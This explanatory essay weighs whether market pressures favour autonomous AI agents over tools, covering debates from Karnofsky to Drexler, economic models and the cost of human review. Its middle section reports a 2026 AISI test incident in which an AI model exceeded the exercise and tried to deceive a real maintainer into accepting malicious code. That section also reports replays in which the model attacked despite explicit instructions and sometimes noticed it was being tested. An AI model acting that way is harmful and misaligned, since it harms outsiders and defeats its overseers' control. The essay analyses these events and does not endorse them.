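# Do commercial pressures push AI towards safer or more dangerous designs?

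## What is being selected, and what would count as safer

Most AI products on sale in 2026 run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and then trained further to follow instructions. The model alone does little for a customer, so someone must also decide how it reasons before it answers, which other programs it can run, what data and accounts it can reach, and when a person checks its work. Here, "architecture" means the model together with these decisions, though engineers often use the word only for the layout of the neural network. Companies compete on these decisions as well as on model quality. The architecture matters for safety because it determines how much an AI system can do before anyone notices a mistake.

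### One repair, three products

If a company's billing software charges some customers twice, a programmer could paste the faulty code into a chat window and ask what is wrong. The model replies with an explanation and a corrected version, but nothing in the company's systems changes until the programmer copies the correction in, tests it and releases it. An AI system like this, which gives answers or proposals and leaves every action to a person, is a tool. It allows for human review, meaning a person's checking of the system's work, before every action, though the person may not do it.

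The company could instead write a short program around the model. For each new fault report, the program calls the model to sort the report by type, calls it again to draft a correction, runs the tests, and calls the model once more to check the draft for security holes. If the tests pass, the draft goes into a queue for a programmer to approve or reject. This is a workflow, a sequence of steps that a programmer fixed in advance, some of which call an AI model. The model may write a bad correction, but it cannot skip the tests or get into the payroll system. The designer decides where people check the work, and may include no human checks at all.

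An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to find out why customers are paying twice and fix it, and grant it access to the code, a test machine and perhaps the live database. The model picks a step, reads the result and picks another, until the tests pass or it reaches a preset limit. *Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own process, from workflows, in which prewritten code directs the model. The agent may pause to ask for help or approval, or it may complete the whole repair before anyone looks. If the company also lets it release the fix, customers may see the result before the programmer does. Long-horizon agents are those that developers build for tasks that would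 take a skilled person many hours or days.

The boundaries are not sharp. An agent that has to ask before every command, for example, is close to being a tool. Anthropic sells access to models, but its guide advises builders to use the simplest design that works, which for many applications is a single well-prepared call to the model. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound because each step builds on the one before. The guide also recommends that people review coding agents' work, since automated tests can show that a correction works without showing that it suits the rest of the system.

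### How selection works on products

A selection pressure is anything that makes some designs spread and others disappear, whether or not anyone intends it. When some AI designs sell or attract investment, other firms copy them and drop the rest, and over time the range of products on offer shifts. The comparison with biology is loose, because firms look ahead, copy on purpose and can decline to build something that would sell.

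Buyers are the most visible selectors, and how they pay affects which designs succeed. Anthropic reports that several customer-support companies charge only for the cases their AI resolves. This favors whichever design closes the most cases. Buyers also influence each other. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, points out that an agent's value to one firm can depend on which agents other firms have bought, since agents of the same type may work better together. Early sales can then lead to more sales, which is one way a product form becomes a dominant design, the form that most makers and buyers adopt.

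Developers and investors select earlier, when they decide which products get built. Selection happens earlier still in training, when a developer runs the model on many tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. A score for finished repairs will favour behaviour that finishes repairs, including behaviour that the person who wrote the scoring rule would have ruled out if they had thought of it. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to an incomplete contract. Just as an employer cannot write down everything an employee should and should not do, a designer cannot put it all into a reward, so the builders of an agent cannot be sure what it is optimising for.

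These pressures may favor different designs. Some writers hold that agents will outcompete tools wherever customers can buy both. But customers also pay for predictability, and Anthropic says workflows are more predictable than agents on well-defined tasks. Hadfield and Koh list the effect of competition on agent design among the questions economists have yet to answer.

Ely and Szentes modelled an extreme case in 2023. In their model, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves, and a few "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one. If the market cannot perfectly distinguish the mutants from machines that work properly, the mutants take over in every stable equilibrium and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on machines that reproduce, so it does not predict what will happen with products such as billing software. But the failure occurs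 because buyers cannot see the trait that matters, and that condition can also arise with such products.

### Three meanings of "dangerous"

An AI product can be dangerous because its errors hurt the buyer. For example, the agent's fix for the double charging might also stop some bills from going out, which loses the company money. A product can also harm outsiders, as when the new code exposes customers' card numbers or the agent damages another firm's server while looking for something it needs. Economists call a harm or benefit an externality when it falls on people outside the sale and so isn't reflected in the price. Finally, a product can be dangerous because people lose control of it, meaning they can no longer direct, correct or stop it.

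The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts both unreliability and loss of control under malfunctions. That makes sense for a list of hazards, but to predict what a market will do we have to separate the two, because they harm different people.

A buyer choosing between products compares V − P − B, where V is what the product is worth to the buyer, P is its price and B is the buyer's own expected losses from the product's errors. This comparison leaves out H, the expected harm to outsiders. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent and a tool cost the same. The agent is worth $100 per repair, with a B of $10 and an H of $60. The tool is worth $60, with a B of $5 and an H of $5. Before subtracting the price, the buyer gains $90 from the agent and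 $55 from the tool, so the buyer chooses the agent. Subtracting H as well leaves $30 for the agent and $50 for the tool. If two rivals then improve the agent, the one that cuts B from $10 to $2 wins customers from the one that cuts H from $60 to $10 and charges $5 more to cover the work.

So competition can make products steadily more reliable for the people who pay without benefiting anyone else. Lawsuits, insurance premiums and bad publicity put part of H back on the buyer or the seller, but how much varies a great deal. Even errors that seem to affect only the buyer can harm others. Hadfield and Koh observe that when many firms run copies of one agent, the copies may make the same mistake at the same time. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when markets lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. No single buyer has a reason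 to pay for an agent that differs from the ones other firms use.

Loss of control is even harder to price. It may well hurt the buyer, but it is rare, it may come late, and customers cannot check for it before buying. A system that nobody needs to supervise looks like the better product until it fails.

### Why long tasks add danger

The usual argument that agents are more dangerous than tools is that they have more opportunities to go wrong. A tool that gives a bad answer has made one mistake, which a person may still catch. An agent that works for two days takes many steps, meets obstacles its users didn't foresee, and has to respond to each. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem within the company. The persistence that let a long-running model solve difficult problems also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited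 internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, then partly restored it after adding new tests and closer monitoring.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, set seven models a hard cybersecurity challenge. The 122 runs used a simulated network with a real internet connection. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the runs an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of that model's 43 runs. In the worst of them, Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code.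 The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence on a very hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the test conditions differed from those ordinary customers get.

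The October follow-up is more informative about the choice between tools and agents. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation and added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But when they let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. An explicit section telling it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. This is about as close as anyone has come to comparing a tool, which answers questions, with an agent, which carries out tasks, while holding the model fixed.

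Six of the seven models in that comparison showed the same gap, though for three of them it was clear only under some wordings of the question. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the cause is training that favours finishing the task, which would be an example of selection by scores, but they describe their evidence as indirect. They also ran a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The improvement in later Claude models is hard to interpret because those models also suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct. All of these results come from cybersecurity challenges, where the task is to attack systems. AISI (2026) nonetheless thinks the problem extends beyond testing, since people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

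Harm to the user, one of the three meanings of danger, hardly featured in the original incident. The people at risk were outsiders, and an outsider's checks stopped the worst attempt. The three replays in which the model disobeyed an explicit instruction by attacking are small-scale examples of loss of control.

### When an agent might be the safer choice

However, an agent can arguably be safer than a tool, because the damage an AI system can do depends on what it can access, and an agent's access can be very limited. The billing agent might work on a copy of the code, with no internet connection, no customer data and no permission to release anything. By contrast, a programmer who is behind schedule might paste a tool's answer into the live system unread. The tool has no permissions of its own, but advice that a person follows unchecked takes effect with all of that person's permissions.

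A person at the end of the process does not always improve the result either. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) in which leaving the decision entirely to the AI beat every combination of human and AI. They also describe a model by Zhong (2025) of decisions that pass along a chain, where each checker may correct an error or introduce one. For yes-or-no decisions with a known right answer, checkers should be ordered by their chance of correcting an error divided by their chance of introducing one, with the highest ratio last. Suppose a tired reviewer corrects 30% of wrong drafts and spoils 10% of right ones, a ratio of 3, while an AI checker corrects 40% and spoils 4%, a ratio of 10. If half the drafts start out wrong, about 29% are still wrong when the person goes last, and about 26% when the AI does. The AI checker alone would leave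 32% wrong, so the person still helps, but should review the drafts before the AI does.

This evidence is about accuracy, so it is relevant to errors that hurt the buyer but much less relevant to harm to outsiders or human control. A reviewer who does not improve accuracy may still be the only person who can stop the agent. The case for the narrow agent also depends on limits that hold whatever the model does. A written instruction did not always stop Mythos 5, but an agent without internet access could not have reached the maintainer. AISI concluded that containment in its own tests should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its bounds, and staff will now have to justify internet access each time they grant it. They had granted it in July so that the agents could download the programs they needed, and a company that wants an agent to fix a billing fault will often grant access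 for the same reason.

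## The argument over whether markets prefer agents to tools

Researchers were arguing about whether people would give AI systems this kind of access long before anyone sold an agent that could use it. The argument goes back to May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Singularity Institute was a charity that worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant a computer far more intelligent than people at everything that matters. It expected such a machine to pursue a goal and wanted to work out in advance how to make that goal harmless. Karnofsky put the chance that this approach would end in disaster above 90%, even if a hundred outstanding experts had checked the design. He thought the institute had overlooked the safer option of building AI that doesn't pursue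 a goal at all.

### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described both tools and agents as first calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then reports that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation. He believed they could do so in nearly all existing software, and he expected AGI to work the same way by default.

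One objection was that even a tool must gather data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool could take its data as fixed and recommend what to collect next. People could later drop particular review steps, once experience showed that the system handled them well. This is sensible engineering, but it could gradually turn a tool into an agent.

Another objection was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would not apply the institute's safety theories either, so the remedy was security measures to prevent the launch. That may be a good answer to the institute, but it does not show that agents would lose in a market. In the comments under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, one reader pointed to autopilots, trading algorithms and driverless cars as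 cases where people had already handed over control for the sake of speed and skill. Another said that the technology for a tool AGI could also be used to build an agent AGI, and that demand for agents would be no lower than before.

### Slow people in fast systems

The independent researcher Gwern developed these remarks into a full argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay expanded over several years. The essay argues that customers want results, and that advice is a substitute for them. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to arrive and would rather not drive. An agent can also act without waiting for a person, an advantage that grows as AI improves.

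Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows why. If people account for a share h of the time a task takes, and the rest of the work becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a billing repair takes two hours, one for the AI to write the correction and one for a programmer to check it, so h = 0.5. If a new model writes corrections 100 times faster, the repair takes one hour and 36 seconds, which is 1.98 times as fast. No model can make the repair fully twice as fast, because the programmer's check still takes an hour. Without that check, the repair takes 36 seconds.

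| How much faster the AI becomes (s) | Speed-up with the programmer | Speed-up without the programmer | Gain from removing the programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 times |
| 10 | 1.82 | 20 | 11 times |
| 100 | 1.98 | 200 | 101 times |

The last column equals 1 + s·h/(1 − h), so it keeps rising with s even though the speed-up with the programmer has almost stopped rising. A firm may then accept an AI that is worse than the person in other respects because it is so much faster. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that put people into every decision could not compete. The same speed makes it hard for anyone to step in before losses mount when an algorithm goes wrong. Staffing adds to the pressure, since a firm whose AI handles ten times as many cases would need ten times as many reviewers.

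The formula assumes that people do the same amount of checking however good the AI becomes. In practice, a company could check only a sample of the corrections, or only those that affect payments, which lowers h while keeping a person involved. The formula also measures time rather than value. A trading firm may profit from saving a thousandth of a second, but a company that releases software once a night gains nothing if a correction is ready an hour sooner. The reviewer's cost is a separate matter, and it changes with the length of the task.

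Gwern adds that people can make results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where each side is a person with a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from moves the machine suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to check the machine, just as drivers who always follow satellite navigation lose the skill to find their own way. Chess is an easy case for removing people, though, because the machine's goal is exactly the player's goal and a blunder harms nobody outside the game.

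Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk that many copies fail together could slow or stop the adoption of agents. But he predicts that buyers will systematically prefer agents unless agents are considerably worse than tools, and that the pressure to adopt them will never go away.

Gwern also disputes that tools are harmless. Google Maps controls no cars, but many drivers follow its advice, and their combined choices can make traffic worse. A person who approves a tool's plan may also miss a drawback that the tool's summary left out. These points do more to weaken Karnofsky's claim about safety than to support the claim that markets prefer agents.

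### Learning by choosing

Gwern puts more weight on a different claim, that agents will also be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program must find, to within a dollar, the payment size between $0 and $1,000 above which a bank asks for extra identification. If it learns from payments picked at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 examples before two of them fall close enough on either side of the limit. If it can choose which payments to ask about, it can start at $500, rule out half the range, and repeat, finding the limit in ten questions. For simple problems of this kind, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

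In harder problems, random data may contain almost nothing useful. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip an object, so its data will contain few successes to learn from. An arm that adjusts after each attempt can improve. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern finds the same advantage inside neural networks, which do better when they can choose which parts of an input to attend to, how long to compute and when to use external memory.

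Few of these choices involve acting on the outside world, such as moving money in someone's bank account. A developer can let a model pick its own training examples in the laboratory and then sell it as a product that only answers questions. AlphaGo, for example, could have been used only to suggest moves to human players. The learning argument therefore supports agency in training much more than agency in the product. It applies to products mainly where a good answer depends on running searches or tests, and a company can permit those without letting the system change anything.

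*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, so engineers cannot get a docile tool just by wanting one. If that is right, a company could sell a model as a tool and find that it still behaves like an agent. The page also gives a simpler reason to expect agents: laboratories are trying to build them because users want them. Only this second claim is about markets. Whether training for effectiveness also makes AIs more driven is a separate question that needs experimental evidence.

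### Can an agent ever be worse than a tool?

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are never worse. An agent can choose to do nothing except give answers, so its options include everything a tool can do. The best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best option in a smaller one:

max V(a) over the agent's options ≥ max V(a) over the tool's options

Here V(a) is the value of option a. The inequality is correct, but it compares the best options, and a buyer gets whichever option the agent picks. Gwern adds the conditions that the agent must have enough data to learn when not to act, and must operate long enough to make up for what it loses by experimenting. A product can fail the first condition in ordinary use. When AISI replayed its July incident, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes attacked an outsider despite instructions not to.

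To include such errors, let p be the share of tasks on which the agent rightly acts, and g the extra value of acting over advising on those tasks. Let q be the share on which it acts wrongly, L the buyer's loss each time, and c the cost per task of supervising the agent and securing its access. The buyer does better with the agent only if

p·g > q·L + c

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent acts correctly on 80% of tasks, gaining $10 more on each than a tool would, and acts wrongly on 5%, losing $200 on each. The average gain is $8 per task and the average loss is $10, so the tool is the better choice even without counting the cost of supervising the agent. If a better model cuts wrong actions to 2%, the average loss falls to $4, and the agent is the better choice as long as supervision costs less than $4 per task.

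So an agent can be worse than a tool for the buyer, but each improvement in reliability makes the agent the better choice for some additional tasks. Since L counts only the buyer's losses, an agent can become the better choice for the buyer while its errors still harm outsiders by more than the buyer gains.

### An economy of services

In 2019 Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a different account of what buyers would want. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* described his starting point as the possibility that future AI will look a lot like current AI, only better. Its example was Google Translate, which could become far better than any human translator and still only translate.

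In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people value AI for the services it performs, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. Developing new services is itself a service, and AI can automate more and more of it. A growing collection of these services, which Drexler called comprehensive AI services, could eventually do anything a general agent could do. Buyers would then have little reason to pay for a general agent.

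Drexler also thought that competition would narrow what each system does. He argued that optimising a system more strongly for a task with definite bounds limits its behaviour further, because optimisation removes any computation not spent on the task. Separate services also have practical advantages for buyers, who can test each component, compare suppliers and have one system check another's work.

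This argument is less opposed to Gwern's than it looks. Drexler argued against a single opaque system that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals. He counted agents with stable, limited tasks among the services that people would buy. An agent that works on a billing fault for two days and then stops would fit into the economy he described, even if nobody watched it. The two writers disagree about whether buyers will go on to want agents with ever broader responsibilities.

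Markets might prefer agents partly because some people only want money. The owner of a collection of services still has to decide what to make and whom to sell it to, while an agent told only to earn as much as possible would make those decisions itself. Drexler listed agents of this kind among the especially difficult problems. He also accepted that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, that connected services might start to behave like an agent nobody had designed, and that someone would probably build AGI unless others actively prevented it.

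Drexler had argued that putting every ability into one system would add complexity for no clear reward. Developers then found that a single language model, trained on text, could translate, write programs and answer medical questions. In his 2023 reassessment of the report, Drexler wrote that this weakened his argument significantly, though not decisively. He thought general agents were likely to be developed and might be easier to build than he had expected. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent was worth more than an organised set of task-focused systems. He also pointed out that a general model makes specialised products cheaper, since a developer can adapt it to a narrow role with some extra training or a page of instructions.

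### One base model, many products

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, reached a related view by considering how developers built language models. His post on the blog Windows on Theory, *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), compares intelligence with physical strength. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, so it makes sense to treat strength as a property of the person and forklift together. Similarly, a model trained to predict text can add intelligence to a person or a program without having aims of its own.

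Barak argued that prediction and action are specialised jobs, and that most of the computation goes into prediction. A developer can train a model on trillions of words that already exist, but a system that learns by acting must wait to see what each action does. He estimated that for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, training the text predictor took 99.9% of the computation, and the extra training that made it a chatbot took the rest. He did not deny that people would build agents or find them useful. Since his estimate, developers have put far more computation into training by trial and error.

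The forklift argument weakens Gwern's claim that tools will be less intelligent, because a tool and an agent can use the same base model. Karnofsky was right that developers can separate calculation from execution, but they can also recombine them. If the expensive part is common to both designs, turning a tool into an agent costs little, and developers can easily meet any customer demand for agents.

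Barak expected that if many agents with different aims shared the same source for most of their intelligence, a world of many competing agents would be more likely than one with a single dominant system. He added that such a world might not be safer.

### Control as something buyers pay for

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will take over many tasks but expect markets to reward well-controlled systems. They argue that a badly controlled system makes too many errors for a business to rely on, so a company that wants to sell automation must first make it dependable. They point to self-driving cars, where safety has been a condition of commercial success.

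Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that a company must choose between approving every action and giving up control. Other industries limit what a machine can reach, monitor it while it runs, audit its work and cut it off when readings leave the normal range. These controls don't require work to stop at each step for a person to review it, so Amdahl's law is a much weaker objection to them. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.

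This is the best reason to doubt that removing people from the loop also removes control. It is strongest for errors that the buyer notices and pays for, such as wrong bills. When the harm falls on outsiders, courts and regulators have to provide most of the incentive for control.

### How large the prize might be

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated what an economy would gain from agents if they worked safely. Sytsma compared a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace human workers and researchers. In simplified notation, the two worlds produce

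Tool World: Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α · (A·(L + ω·N))^(1−α)

Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω, which ranges from 1 to 10, is the number of people whose work each agent can do. The exponent α is 0.35. If agents did as much work as all the human workers, and nothing else changed, output would be 2^0.65 times as large, a rise of about 57%.

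AI also speeds up research, which raises A. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. In Agent World, each AI researcher counts as at least one additional person, and the number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, falling hardware prices can make the number of agents grow faster than the stock of hardware.

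Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, each with different values for the uncertain quantities. Average annual growth was 1.8% without AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. A few runs with explosive growth raised the Agent World average, and the median was 4.6%. By 2045 Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's. Tool World came out slightly ahead in about 2% of the runs, where agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

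Most of the gains came when agents made up nearly all of the research workforce. Economies where agents made up less than a quarter of it grew only a little faster than Tool World, while those above 90% grew much faster. If this held in reality, a country that adopted agents cautiously would see little benefit at first, and the pressure to remove the remaining people would grow as adoption continued.

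The model's assumptions produce much of this result. Sytsma calls Agent World's lead unsurprising, because the size of the human population limits Tool World by definition. The model also lets tools raise output only through research, so a tool that helps a programmer or a nurse do ordinary work faster adds nothing directly. Agent World assumes that AI and human workers are perfect substitutes, that the economy adjusts without friction and that agents cause no serious harm, so the figures are closer to an upper bound on the gains from agents than to a forecast.

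Sytsma also calculated that safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output for Tool World to be the better choice over those 20 years. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk and therefore gives less weight to the runs with very high growth. Sytsma considers this threshold fairly low, given the damage a catastrophe would do. But buyers in a market don't make the planner's choice. A firm that buys an agent keeps much of what it gains, while a safer world benefits everyone, including the firm's competitors, so every firm could buy agents even if society as a whole preferred tools.

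### What each position predicts

The RAND model measures an incentive and does not forecast which products will sell, but the other positions can be tested against market evidence.

| Position | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Advanced AI mostly remains software that proposes actions, because developers can leave out the execution and caution tells them to | Developers who could sell either form drop the approval step |
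| Gwern | Buyers remove human checks as AI improves, soonest where speed pays best | Buyers keep approving each action even where agents make fewer costly errors than people |
| Drexler | Buyers choose many bounded services, including agents whose tasks have a definite end | Agents with open-ended remits displace specialised products |
| Barak | Many different tools and agents run on a few shared base models | Agents need separate models, with most of their ability coming from learning by action |
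| Narayanan and Kapoor | Agents gain freedom only as controls improve, and badly controlled products fail | Badly controlled products keep their customers after serious failures |

Sales of agents count against Karnofsky's expectation, but they do little to distinguish between the other views, which all leave room for agents. More informative evidence is how long buyers let agents run, which accounts agents can reach, and when people must approve their work. If buyers relax those limits only after error rates have fallen, that fits both Gwern's view and Narayanan and Kapoor's. The two views make different predictions about cases where buyers relax the limits first, or where the errors harm someone other than the buyer.

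## How costs change as tasks get longer

The cost of the finished work partly determines how long a buyer lets an agent run. A longer task needs more computing and gives the agent more chances to fail, so the buyer pays for more failed attempts and for more hours of human review to identify them. To add up these costs, we need a model of how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

### A half-life for agents

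The main evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of them. It then fits a curve of the agent's success against human time. The agent's time horizon, or T50, is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. T50 measures how hard a task the agent can manage rather than how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

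The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Suppose a task consists of many steps, the agent must get every one right, and the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in each hour's worth of work. If s is the chance of getting through one hour, the chance of getting through t hours is s^t. T50 is the length at which this chance equals one half, so s = 0.5^(1/T50), and

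success = 0.5^(t/T50)

An agent with a T50 of 16 hours then has a 4.2% chance of failing in each task-hour, the work a person would do in an hour. It completes a 16-hour task half the time, a 32-hour task a quarter of the time and a 40-hour task 18% of the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord compares this to radioactive decay, with T50 as the half-life. Like an atom's chance of decaying, the agent's chance of failing in the next task-hour does not depend, in this model, on how long it has already lasted.

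Buyers often need an agent to succeed more than half the time, which limits them to shorter tasks. An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its T50, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. For the agent with a T50 of 16 hours, that is about five hours at 80% and about 14 minutes at 99%.

### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Gus Hamilton re-analysed METR's data in January 2026 with a formula that allows the risk to change as the work goes on. It uses the Weibull distribution, a standard model of how long things last before they fail:

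success = exp(−ln 2 × (t/T50)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's formula. If k is below 1, failure grows less likely as the work proceeds, as with a machine whose faults mostly show up in its first weeks, and if k is above 1, it grows more likely. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton was probably right, because the estimate of k was below 1 for every model. With k = 0.7, the agent with a T50 of 16 hours completes a 40-hour task 27% of the time instead of 18%. But it does worse on short tasks, reaching 99% reliability only on those of about two minutes. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord points out that with METR's curve, the task length for 99% reliability is about 20 times longer. So nobody has a good estimate of the longest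 task an agent can do when it must almost never fail.

Average success can also fall in the pattern Hamilton found even if the risk of failure per hour stays constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. In the first hour, the agent fails on 30% of tasks. Hard tasks tend to fail sooner, so easy tasks make up a growing share of those still running, and the average risk drops to 24% in the second hour and 19% in the third. Ord noted this possibility in 2025, and Zhao (2026) used it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* to prove that horizon curves like these cannot show whether the risk declines within a task.

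Zhao then used the fact that each agent in METR's data attempts the same task several times. If the risk is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at one task as to succeed once at a task twice as long. If the risk falls as the work proceeds, the single task with the same chance of success must be more than twice as long, because the second half of a long task is safer than a fresh start. Zhao could not show a falling risk for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older dataset, the matching task was reliably less than twice as long, which points towards a rising risk. In the newer dataset, the same was true of three of the five models that allowed the strictest comparison, but of none when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people.

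The risk may rise because errors compound, or only because tasks get harder for an AI faster than they get longer for a person. Runs that fail together for some shared reason could also produce this pattern. The cause matters less for estimating costs, because a buyer needs to know how often the agent succeeds at each length, and Hamilton's formula can summarise that whichever explanation is right. But a buyer should not relax human review late in a run on the assumption that the risky part is over.

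### The cost of one finished task

A forum post on agent economics from February 2026 combined these formulas with prices. One attempt at a task that would take t hours by hand costs t(m + r·w), where m is the price of computing per task-hour, w is the hourly cost of a skilled person, and r is the time a person spends reviewing each attempt, as a share of t.

The buyer always pays for a first attempt. If S is the chance of success, the buyer pays for a second attempt with probability 1 − S, for a third with probability (1 − S)², and so on. These add up to 1/S attempts on average, so

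cost per success = t(m + r·w) / S

The post assumed an agent takes 80 steps per task-hour at $0.22 each, so m = $17.60 per task-hour. The price per step depends on the model, and it rises if the model writes out long reasoning before it acts. The post's other assumptions were w = $150, r = 20% and k = 0.7.

An agent that succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks (a T50 of 16 hours) has a 27% chance of completing a 40-hour task, so the buyer needs about 3.7 attempts on average to get one success. Each attempt uses $704 of computing, or about $2,600 per success. A reviewer also spends eight hours on each attempt, at $1,200, which adds about $4,500 per success. The total is about $7,100, compared with $6,000 for a person to do the job.

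A person costs w·t, so the agent is cheaper whenever

S > r + m/w

Computing costs about 12% as much as a person's time, so with a 27% chance of success, the agent is cheaper only if reviewing each attempt takes less than about 15% of the task time, or six hours. Task length affects this condition only through the chance of success, S, so the same percentage limit applies to any task 2.5 times as long as the agent's T50.

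| Task length ÷ T50 | Chance of success (k = 0.7) | Attempts per success (k = 0.7) | Most review the agent can bear (k = 0.7) | Most review if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 1.5 | 54% | 59% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 32% | 3.1 | 21% | 13% |
| 2.5 | 27% | 3.7 | 15% | 6% |
| 4 | 16% | 6.2 | 4% | none |
| 8 | 5% | 19.5 | none | none |

With review at 20% and k = 0.7, the agent costs less than the person on tasks up to about twice its T50. If review were free, the limit would be about five times its T50.

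### Why the pressure falls on human review

In the example, review makes up 63% of the agent's cost. Halving the price of computing saves about $1,300 per finished task, and halving review saves about $2,200. The price of computing tends to fall from year to year, while wages do not. If computing became free, the agent could still be economical with review of up to 27% of the task time, so cheap computing makes thorough review easier to afford. But review would then be the only cost, and a manager could save more only by cutting it, at about $224 per finished task for each percentage point.

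A company cannot simply remove r from the formula, because it needs review to learn which attempts succeeded. If it accepts the first attempt unchecked, it pays $704 and gets sound work 27% of the time. This is cheaper than employing a person if each failure costs the company less than about $7,200, including the value of the missing work. For most week-long jobs, a failure probably costs more. But that threshold includes only the company's own losses, so companies are most tempted to skip review when failures mainly hurt outsiders.

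The forum post also simulates two firms that sell agents' work, only one of which has people review the work before selling it. The firm without review earns more on each job but loses customers. Even when only a tenth of its customers leave after a month with a bad result, the firm with review has made more total profit after about 15 months. The simulation uses invented rates of customer loss, and its result depends on customers who buy often and can recognise bad work. The threat of losing customers offers no protection when a company uses agents for its own internal work, or when a customer orders one audit a year.

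### Where the calculation can go wrong

The formula assumes that a person reviews every attempt in full, but software can often discard the failures first. If automatic tests caught every failed attempt at no cost, a person would review only the one that passed, and the 40-hour task would cost about $3,800 with the same eight-hour review. That review could take more than half the task time before the agent lost its cost advantage. Real tests miss some failures, so the true saving is smaller. Still, cost pressure mainly discourages reviewing failures, and good tests can make a careful human check at the end affordable.

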